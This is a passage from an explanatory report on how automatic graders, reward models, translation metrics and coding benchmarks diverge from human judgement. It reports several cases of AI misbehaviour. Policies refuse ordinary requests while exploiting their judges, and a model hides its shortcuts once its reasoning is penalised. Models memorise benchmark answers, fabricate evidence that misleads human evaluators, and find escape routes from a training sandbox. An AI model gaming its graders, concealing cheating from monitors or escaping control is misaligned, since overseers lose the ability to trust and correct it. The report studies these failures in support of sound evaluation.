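In an experiment of this kind, the reference score defines quality, so the policy that refused ordinary requests counts as one of the best. Liu and colleagues could recognise it as a failure only by applying a standard from outside the experiment. When the training score rises and the reference score falls, the policy has exploited something that the graders disagree about, but when both rise, the policy may have improved or may have found an error that the graders share. Gao and colleagues' curves have the same limitation, since any weakness that the small reward models inherited from the large one would count as quality.

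A grader less like the one used in training did not reveal the problem either. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the judge, scoring format and prompts all differed from those in training. On creative writing, the Llama policy won 89.6 per cent of its comparisons, compared with 85.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5, a leading commercial model at the time, and 92.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3.

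The policy scored only 39.1 per cent on Arena-Hard's difficult technical prompts, and the policies trained from the other two language models did worse on the benchmark. But when Liu and colleagues trained the Llama model with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, it reached 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the technical prompts, again by misleading the benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1. Neither GPT-4.1 nor the Arena-Hard prompts were used in training, so the evaluation was separate by the usual standard, and a developer could have published the result in good faith and still been wrong.

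### When the reference grader favours similar judges

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows that two graders of stories can disagree widely, and that results can depend heavily on the choice of reference grader. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit. It picked the more popular story in 79 per cent of new pairs. They used this model as the reference grader to label data for smaller judges, then used those judges to train policies to write stories. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and training made stories like that one more likely.

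The researchers saved the policy's stories every ten steps and turned pairwise verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. In one run, between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from the reference grader fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are separate, so a rating on one means nothing on the other, but a difference within a scale implies a probability of winning:

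1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

By this formula, the policy's own judge would prefer the later version's story to the earlier version's about 72 per cent of the time, but the reference grader would do so about 15 per cent of the time.

The rating of 803 was the highest in the run, so some of the fall may be due to luck. The reference rating also dropped by 76 points between steps 450 and 460. But at step 450 it was already 226 points below its peak, so the two graders had clearly diverged. Raychev and colleagues do not claim that people would have liked the later stories less, because they did not ask any readers. Their reference grader was trained on votes on human-written stories, and the policy's stories may have been unlike any of those.

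The judge in that run reasoned before giving its verdict. Judges of this kind agreed with the reference grader on human-written stories more often than judges that answered immediately, but the policies trained with them usually did worse. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the judge that answered immediately reached the higher peak on the reference scale. Training a judge for too long could also make the resulting policy worse. According to the reference grader, one reasoning judge produced a better policy at an intermediate stage of its training, when its accuracy was 79.2 per cent, than at a later stage, when its accuracy was 82.3 per cent.

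Raychev and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Liu and colleagues, whose reasoning judges produced the policies with the highest reference scores. The reference grader in Liu and colleagues' study reasoned before scoring, while the one in Raychev and colleagues' study did not. In both studies, the reference grader gave higher scores to policies trained with judges that matched it in this respect. Raychev and colleagues say this match may partly explain their result, but they have not tested it.

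They asked another model, with 235 billion parameters, to compare the best stories from the two kinds of training. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the reference ratings implied that the policy trained by the judge that answered immediately should win about 69 per cent of comparisons, but it won 17 of 40. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the ratings implied about 82 per cent, and it won 25 of 40. Overall, the policies trained by judges that answered immediately won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show which kind of training produced better stories. The new judge was also a Qwen3 model, so it may share some of the reference grader's preferences.

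Reading the stories exposed another problem. At the peak of the run with a 4-billion-parameter judge that answered immediately, 94 per cent of the stories had the same opening line. A grader that compares two stories for one prompt cannot detect this repetition across prompts, though anyone who read twenty of the stories would notice it.

### The same judge on new prompts, or a new judge

Outside experiments of this kind, developers must decide how much separation between training and evaluation is practical. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used the same judge for both but held out some questions for evaluation. They generated about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with a weighted list of marking criteria. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer without seeing the documents, while the judge, gpt-oss-20b, scored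 the answers using the source passage and the criteria. On the held-out questions, the average score rose from 26.1 to 71.7 per cent.

Like any test on held-out data, this check can detect memorised answers but not whether a model has learned what the judge scores highly. The near-perfect scores that Liu and colleagues' policies got from the non-reasoning judges were also on held-out prompts, so the policies that collapsed on the reference scale would have looked like complete successes if they had been judged in the same way as Bhattarai and colleagues' model. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not rule out this kind of exploitation, and that they have not compared their judge with people or with other judges.

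They do have some evidence that doesn't depend on the judge. They tested the model on four reasoning benchmarks with fixed answer keys.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (a harder selection from GPQA) | 24.2% | 32.3% |

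A model cannot raise its score against an answer key by inventing a rule or flattering a judge, so these gains make it less likely that the model learned only how to get higher scores from gpt-oss-20b. They are much smaller than the gain in the judge's score, but the tasks differ, so the gap does not measure how much that score was inflated. On GPQA, where questions have four options, the original model scored no better than chance, and some of the improvement could come from answering in the expected format. All the results come from a single training run.

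Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions, using either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b as the judge. They then scored the trained policies on separate test questions with a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, which had no role in training them. This can expose a policy that has exploited a weakness specific to its training judge, which Bhattarai and colleagues' check cannot do because it changed only the questions.

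A separate judge also lets researchers test which ways of judging work well for training. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, the policy trained on ratings scored higher with the separate judge. Training scores alone could not have shown this, since a point from one kind of judge need not mean the same as a point from the other. A likely reason for the better results is that ratings produce fewer ties. The learning procedure compares several answers to the same question, and answers that all get the same score provide no training signal.

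The outside judge still shares weaknesses with the training judges. It used criteria in the same form, so if a list of criteria leaves out something patients need to know, none of the judges will penalise an answer for omitting it. The outside judge, gpt-oss-120b, is also from the same family as gpt-oss-20b, one of the training judges. Across the comparisons of ratings with true-or-false verdicts, gpt-oss-120b scored policies trained by gpt-oss-20b higher than policies trained by Qwen2.5-3B in 15 of 16 cases. The simplest explanation is that gpt-oss-20b is the better judge, but a preference shared by the two gpt-oss models would produce the same pattern. A strong judge from a third family could help distinguish these explanations.

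Zhang and colleagues also used judges to choose among answers from models they did not train further. Selecting the best of 4 answers raised the outside judge's scores by an average of 7.8 points, and selecting the best of 40 raised them by 17.2. The scores showed no sign of a peak, but the best of 40 corresponds to a d of only 1.65, well short of the range Gao and colleagues explored.

### When a measurement enters training by accident

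Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of cheating, such as a plan to make a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The reasoning is a held-out measurement as long as training does not optimize it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

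During training, open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61 per cent, while features of its solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26 per cent more common. A developer who relied on the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the 26 per cent increase applies to shortcuts in general, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

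In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop, rather than longer training alone. Unlike the reference-grader experiments, this comparison did not need a model to stand in for the truth, because Google could check the reasoning against the solutions.

The developers had not meant to train on the reasoning, so anyone describing their intended training objective would have listed the reasoning as a separate measurement. To know whether a measurement is held out, a developer has to trace what information reaches the reward. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Such penalties might discourage cheating, but Google forgoes them so that it can still use the reasoning to detect cheating.

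## Comparing automatic scores with human judgement in translation and code

Most of the reference-grader experiments used one model to check another. In translation and programming, researchers can instead compare automatic scores with the judgement of experts, such as bilingual readers or the maintainers who decide which changes a software project accepts. Developers in both fields also optimise their systems for automatic scores, so researchers can check how closely the scores still match human judgement afterwards.

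### Choosing translations with a metric

Translation researchers use two main kinds of metric. BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference translation. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Neural metric scores usually match human judgement more closely, so developers have started using these metrics inside translation systems too.

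One such use is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. A translation model often works by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next word at each step. With MBR, the model instead writes n candidate translations, y₁ to yₙ, and a metric M compares each candidate with all of them, as if each were a correct reference. The system outputs the candidate yᵢ with the highest average:

(1/n) Σⱼ M(yᵢ, yⱼ)

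The reasoning is that a good translation should resemble most other plausible ones. Scoring the output against the human reference with the same metric can be misleading even though this procedure never uses that reference, because the data are held out but the metric is not. If a candidate won because COMET overrates that kind of sentence, COMET will probably overrate it again in the report.

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) define metric interference as using the same metric, or related ones, for both tuning and evaluation. They used the 7-billion-parameter translation model Tower-v2 to generate 20 candidates for each sentence of an English-to-Chinese test set, then chose among them with different metrics.

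| How the system chose | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.2 | 72.9 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.2 | 72.8 | 43.5 | 44.0 |

Using COMET to choose translations raised the COMET score by more than a point. Earlier research suggests that human judges agree with a lead of that size over 90 per cent of the time, but Pombal and colleagues think this figure is too optimistic when the system has used COMET to choose. BLEU and chrF fell sharply. Some of that fall may not reflect worse translations, because both metrics penalise a good translation that uses different words from the reference.

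The researchers then compared changes in COMET and chrF on individual sentences. For comparison, they first improved the translations without relying on any metric, by replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with one ten times larger. The two scores moved in the same direction on more than 70 per cent of sentences. When they instead used COMET to choose translations, the scores agreed on about 63 per cent of sentences, but on about a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost two points on average.

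A developer could choose by COMET and report BLEURT, but the two metrics' scores have a correlation of 0.75 across sentences. Part of that correlation reflects real quality rather than shared errors. However, choosing by BLEURT also inflated COMET relative to chrF, though less than choosing by COMET did. In English to Chinese, choosing by either metric slightly lowered the other's score. In the other three language directions, the neural metrics all agreed with one another, so a developer who checked one against another would have seen no sign of a problem.

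Language-model judges had the same problem. In Chinese-to-English translation, choosing outputs by their Prometheus 2 score raised the average score from that judge from 3.54 to 4.06 and slightly raised the score from a second judge, InstructScore. Choosing by InstructScore also raised both. COMET and chrF fell each time, so choosing with one judge and reporting the other would have hidden the disagreement with these two metrics.

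Human ratings confirmed that COMET scores were too high for systems that used COMET to choose their translations. At WMT24, a 2024 translation competition, a version of Tower-v2 that used MBR with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking. The organisers based that ranking on two other neural metrics, MetricX and COMETKiwi. Human evaluators did not rank the system first in every pair, and they put GPT-4 first in English to Chinese.

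### Correcting the score without human ratings

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which estimates the COMET score a translation would have received if COMET had not influenced the choice. It works in three steps:

1. Score translations from an unaffected system with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a model to predict each COMET score from the other scores.
3. Score the affected system's translations with the other metrics, and report the predicted COMET score instead of the actual one.

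The correction cannot remove errors that the other metrics share with COMET.

To test MINTADJUST, the researchers compared metrics with human rankings from WMT24, using a measure that equals 1 when a metric matches both the human ranking and its level of confidence. Across all pairs that included the affected system, MINTADJUST scored 0.8278 and plain COMET 0.8277. In comparisons with only the strongest systems, which are harder to rank, the scores were 0.6846 and 0.6775. The neural metrics COMETKiwi, MetricX and XCOMET all did slightly worse than plain COMET in both tests, so replacing the compromised metric with any of them would not have helped.

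One version of MINTADJUST, trained on more systems and using only metrics that need a reference, reached 0.8656. But Pombal and colleagues tried 18 versions on the same human rankings, so the best result is probably somewhat too high. Versions that used only metrics of word and character overlap did worst, at 0.65 or below. Those metrics make errors that differ more from COMET's, but they also measure quality much less well.

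### Filtering training data

Developers also use metrics to select training data. Pombal and colleagues drew four sets of 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million translated examples. They chose one set at random and filled each of the others with the examples that scored highest on one metric (COMETKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX). They trained a small language model on each set.

Interference was milder here. In English to Chinese translation, the three models trained on filtered data beat the one trained on randomly selected data in 25 of 27 comparisons across nine metrics. BLEU rose in every case. The filtering metric was used only to select examples for the model to imitate, so it affected the output only indirectly.

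The model trained on data chosen by COMETKiwi got the highest COMETKiwi score, and the same pattern held for XCOMET and MetricX. A developer could reasonably conclude from these results that filtering helps, but would need human ratings to decide which filter to use.

### When human ratings support the gain

Choosing translations by a metric can still produce better ones. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, had models write up to 1,024 translations of each sentence and kept the one that scored highest on COMETKiwi. They evaluated the results with several other metrics instead of COMETKiwi, and asked four bilingual annotators to rate English-to-Japanese translations.

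| Model size (parameters) | Human rating, one translation | Human rating, best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Ratings rose for every model, but across the widely spoken languages in the study, BLEU and chrF++ (a variant of chrF) peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly. A developer who relied on these two metrics would have underestimated the benefit.

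The size of the gain is uncertain. The annotators rated only 50 passages per model, and the 7-billion-parameter model's single translations scored below those of the smaller model, which may be chance. The single translations were random samples, and greedy decoding usually gives a stronger baseline, so part of the gain may come from avoiding bad samples. Because the annotators rated only the two extremes, their ratings cannot show whether quality peaked in between.

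The models translated English to Icelandic poorly. The neural metrics again rose steadily with more candidates, while BLEU and chrF++ fell for all but the largest model. Here the fall reflected a real problem, as Tan and colleagues found that many of the chosen translations mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. The metrics had diverged in much the same way for Japanese, but there the annotators agreed with the neural metrics.

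Training on a metric can push a system further than choosing with one. Tan and colleagues reproduced an earlier method that uses a larger version of COMETKiwi as the reward in reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter model translating English to Chinese, the results were:

| Method | XCOMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One translation | 73.6 | 35.2 |
| Best of 1,024 | 79.1 | 35.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.0 | 27.8 |

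Selection and reinforcement learning raised XCOMET by similar amounts, but only reinforcement learning greatly reduced BLEU. Unlike selection, training can move the model towards translations it would otherwise hardly ever have produced.

### Tests as both reward and score

Programs have an advantage over translations in that a computer can run them. A developer can therefore reward a model in training when its code passes a set of tests, and report the share of new problems on which its code passes. For example, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the reward for a programming model as

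R = S − λC

where S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is its cost, and λ sets the penalty for cost, which varies with the level of effort the user requests. Cognition makes the programming agent Devin.

Tests cover only what their author thought to check, so code can pass them and still be hard to read, break something elsewhere or ignore the project's conventions. If similar tests determine both the training reward and the reported score, neither will reflect these faults.

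METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared test results with human review twice. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests on 38 per cent of them, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers reviewed some of the agent's changes and found none that a project could accept into its code without further work.

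That sample was small, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. The changes addressed 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, and the maintainers did not know who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. A model as good as the original programmers would therefore have had a merge rate well below 100 per cent.

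METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, merge rates were about 24 percentage points below test scores on average, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The adjustment assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. Suppose they accept 34 per cent of a model's changes. Dividing by 0.68 implies that half are good. If reviewers also accept one bad change in ten, the share q of good changes satisfies

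0.68q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.34

so q is only about 0.41. The adjusted gap may therefore be too small. On the other hand, maintainers might have recognised some human changes from years earlier, which would make 0.68 too high and the adjusted gap too large.

The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable, and rated about 85 per cent of the human changes at 80 per cent or more. When METR counted every change above that level as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores, so disagreement over final details does not explain the result.

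Some rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem. METR cautions that the models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might fix many of the faults. Test scores also rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but this evidence is weak. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

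### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a real bug or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the description and the old code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others check that the rest of the program still works. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

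OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. In one problem, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had requested.

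Those flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible and the rest were sound, a model could score at most about 84 per cent without cheating, and the best published score had already reached 80.9 per cent. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated that only 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were flawed, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

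Models could pass some of the unfair tests if they had seen the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that all three could reproduce original fixes or exact details of some problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention. It apparently knew the parameter from the software's release notes. If scores on the benchmark improve further, it could be because models remember these projects better, not because they program better.

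The tests could therefore reject good code and accept code that maintainers would turn down. But when METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only one of 27 tasks. This result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's. OpenAI counted tests that could reject a valid solution, concentrating on problems that a strong model often failed, while METR counted valid solutions that the tests had actually rejected.

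OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 27.4 per cent of the tasks broken, and a separate group of software engineers judged 34.1 per cent broken. The two groups differed most on tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents.

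### Grading whether a maintainer would accept the change

Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode tries to automate more of the maintainer's judgement. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how maintainers of open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing down what they would require before accepting a change. The grader applies several kinds of check:

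- Hidden tests check whether the change works. If a valid solution uses unexpected names, a language model can adapt the tests to fit it.
- The project's own commands check that the program still builds and follows its style rules.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, as evidence that they detect the original problem.
- Limits on files and lines catch unnecessary changes.
- A language model reads the change and compares it with the maintainer's written criteria.

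The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero, and any other solution's score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. In one task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but printed the rest directly. The user would see the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would pass. The maintainer had made consistent use of the function a blocker because a later change to the function could otherwise separate the first line from the rest.

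Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the version released in October, which has 43 per cent more blocking criteria, larger tasks, and more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, an agent may be told of a fault in one part of a program and have to notice the same fault in another. Every model in Cognition's comparison scored lower on this version than on the previous one, 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
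|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Maintainers wrote FrontierCode's criteria but do not read each solution, so it is still an automatic grader. A developer who trained on it could teach a model to exploit differences between the criteria and the maintainers' actual opinions. For example, FrontierCode requires an agent's tests to fail on the old code. A test that only imports a newly created function would satisfy this rule, because the function does not exist in the old code, but it would not check whether the function works. Another criterion might catch this particular trick.

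Task authors look for such tricks by trying to pass with deliberately bad solutions and by asking Devin to find some. A model can search for much longer during training. Cognition tested the security of the isolated environment in which it trained a later model, SWE-2.1, and also tasked the model with escaping from it. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), the model found new weaknesses four times during training, even after extensive human testing.

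Cognition both runs FrontierCode and trains models. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) say in *SWE-1.7* that the company applied its principles of good software engineering first to evaluation, with FrontierCode, and now to training. Sharing principles could lead the company's training checks and its benchmark to share errors, though it is not the same as training on the benchmark's tasks or grader. For SWE-2, Cognition used earlier versions of the model to find and fix weaknesses in its training checks, which should reduce the errors those versions could exploit.

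Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and reported its main result on FrontierCode 1.1, where SWE-2 scored 5.8 points above Kimi K3. On version 2.0, the lead was 6.2 points, so the improvement was not specific to the older tasks. SWE-2 fell from 2.4 points ahead of Grok 4.7 to 4.7 points behind, but Kimi K3 fell by about as much relative to Grok, which suggests that the weakness came from the original model. Version 2.0 largely keeps the earlier grading method, so the change of benchmark mainly tests the models on new data.

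A month after the release of FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition introduced SWE-2.1, which scored 41.3 per cent on that benchmark, compared with 24.1 per cent for SWE-2. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.1, an outside benchmark, rose even more, from 24.2 to 50.0 per cent, so it is unlikely that SWE-2.1 had only learned to satisfy FrontierCode's grader. But SWE-2.1 beat Kimi K3.1 by 21 points on FrontierCode and lost to it by almost 10 on Terminal-Bench. Cognition may have trained its model to do what maintainers want, or the model may have picked up habits that only Cognition's graders reward. Blind review by maintainers who had no part in the benchmark could distinguish these explanations.

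Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models cannot memorise them, as they did with SWE-bench Verified, but this also makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info". Kaggle also keeps its answers secret, but it hosts other people's entries, whereas Cognition enters its own models.

### How much human review can measure

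Maintainers can reject a change for a reason that nobody wrote down in advance. They are also inconsistent. They accepted only 68 per cent of changes that had previously been merged, and their standards may shift as they see more AI-written code.

Human review is also too imprecise for many everyday development decisions. METR's maintainers reviewed about 60 test-passing changes from each of the three newest models. If the true acceptance rate is 50 per cent, the standard error for each model is about 6.5 percentage points. A developer would need about 800 independent reviews per model for a five-point difference between two models to equal two standard errors. Reviewing both models' solutions to the same tasks could reduce that number.

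Developers will therefore keep using automatic scores to choose between similar checkpoints. A few dozen human reviews can still reveal an error as large as the one METR found, if the reviewers see the finished system's outputs and the developer has not trained on their approval.

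## Preference studies and leaderboards: what a win rate shows

Human review is a useful check on a system that was not trained to win reviewers' approval, but chatbots usually are. Their developers train them on the preferences of people, or of a language model that stands in for people, and then report a win rate based on more preferences of the same kind.

### One kind of preference, used three times

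The summariser's win rate was only partly independent of its reward model, because both relied on labellers' choices, and the same is true of a typical chatbot. The final comparison may use new questions and even new labellers, but the labellers' habits of judgement are much the same. If people tend to prefer confident answers, the reward model learns to score confidence highly, the chatbot becomes more confident, and the win rate goes up.

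Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three functions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Developers want correctness, as careful experts with unlimited time would judge it. They report the verdict of an individual person in a hurry, and they train on an automatic reward that imitates that verdict. The reward and the verdict are therefore likely to share errors.

Meta made an early attempt to separate the training function from the reported one with its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. It trained two reward models on its own labellers' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. To check that their scores were not drifting away from human preferences, it also scored new versions of the chat models with a more general reward model, trained on public preference data, and asked human raters to compare the main versions with other chatbots. Meta reported no drift.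 But the general reward model was also trained on preferences, so it could share any bias common to most labellers.

### The case for training on the win rate

Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can justify, and they use it to find faults in popular training methods. One of these, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on stored comparisons without a separate reward model. Suppose the stored data contain answers A and B. A change to the model can improve how it ranks A against B while making it more likely to write a worse third answer that the data don't cover. The DPO loss then improves, but the win rate falls. Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise developers to choose DPO checkpoints by win rate rather than by loss.

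A simpler method trains the model to imitate the preferred answer in each pair. If both answers come from the original model, the best win rate this can reach against that model is

½ + 2 · Var(v)

Here v is the probability that the judge prefers a given answer to a random one from the original model, and the variance is taken over the model's answers and averaged over prompts. If the judge likes all the answers equally, the variance is zero and training does not improve the win rate. If the judge ranks them strictly, v is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12, and the limit is two thirds. Imitating more pairs of the same kind will not raise this limit.

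Their experiments used a single "oracle" judge for each dataset, both to relabel the training comparisons and to calculate the final win rate. This is a fair way to compare how well methods satisfy a judge, but it doesn't test whether the judge's verdicts are good. Even training directly on the oracle's verdicts, so that the training and reporting functions matched perfectly, brought no clear benefit. The best of 12 reinforcement-learning settings then reached win rates of 68.4 per cent on one dataset and 66.7 per cent on the other, compared with 70.5 and 66.7 per cent for the best of 12 with one type of learned reward model.

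Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, match the training objective to a further detail of how people use the model. Developers often show users only the best of N answers, but train the model as if users would see its first attempt. InfAlign trains for the win rate after this selection, much as training on pass@k allows for several attempts at a problem. It has three steps:

1. Replace each raw reward with the probability that the answer would beat one from the original model on the same prompt. This puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale.
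2. Transform this probability to suit the way the developer will pick answers. If users will see the best of N, rare excellent answers matter more than usual. If an attacker will repeat a harmful request until the safeguards fail, rare terrible answers matter more.
3. Train on the transformed reward with the usual KL penalty.

Balashankar and colleagues' method improved the win rate after selection by up to 3 to 8 per cent over other methods on tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and summarising. Their theory uses the same reward for training and the win rate, but they used a separate judge in their experiments.

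Without a separate judge, the win rate can be almost meaningless. Suppose a grader picks the best of N answers and then compares it with one new answer from the same model. All N + 1 answers are equally likely to be the grader's favourite, so if there are no ties, the chosen answer wins with probability

N/(N + 1)

When the same grader selects the best answer and compares it with a single new sample, the best of 4 wins 80 per cent of the time and the best of 100 wins 99 per cent, whatever the grader rewards. A grader that gave higher scores to answers with more commas would produce the same win rates. Balashankar and colleagues prove a more general result: under similar assumptions, the rewards from the first step of their method have the same distribution for every reward model. Using a second judge is more informative. If the two graders' scores are normally distributed with a correlation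 of 0.5, the best of 100 wins about 83 per cent of the second judge's comparisons, and if the scores are unrelated it wins half. A correlation of 0.5 may still arise because both graders give higher scores to answers with more commas.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-N selection. Earlier theorists measured success by average true reward and found this method inferior to a more complicated one. Sriraman and Block object that a numerical true reward is a somewhat artificial idea if people only ever compare answers. They measure success by win rate instead, and prove that best-of-N is then optimal for a well-chosen N, provided the reward model agrees with the true preferences on most pairs of ordinary answers.

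Selecting the highest-scoring of N answers can still go badly wrong when N is too large. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that one in a hundred is terrible and is ranked at the top. Its ranking still matches the true one on about 98 per cent of random pairs, but a larger N makes it more likely that a terrible answer is in the sample and gets selected.

| Answers to choose from, N | Win rate according to the reward model | True win rate |
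|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 82% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | Under 1% |

A developer who consulted only the reward model would always choose a larger N. To find the best value, about 10 here, the developer needs another judge. Sriraman and Block also propose a modified selection rule whose performance provably does not decline as N grows, though the developer must set the rule's strength too.

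### When approval rises and correctness does not

These arguments do not establish how good the judge is. Wen and colleagues tested human judges on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and judges had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run their own tests. The 35 judges for the first task were fluent readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and the ten for the second were students who knew Python. Wen and colleagues paid them more for correct verdicts and did not tell them which model had produced an answer.

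The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. For programming they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

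| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

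Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but a developer who reported approval would have announced an improvement each time. In the first case, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions the model could answer don't affect it.

The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote less readable code, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed them. One such program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

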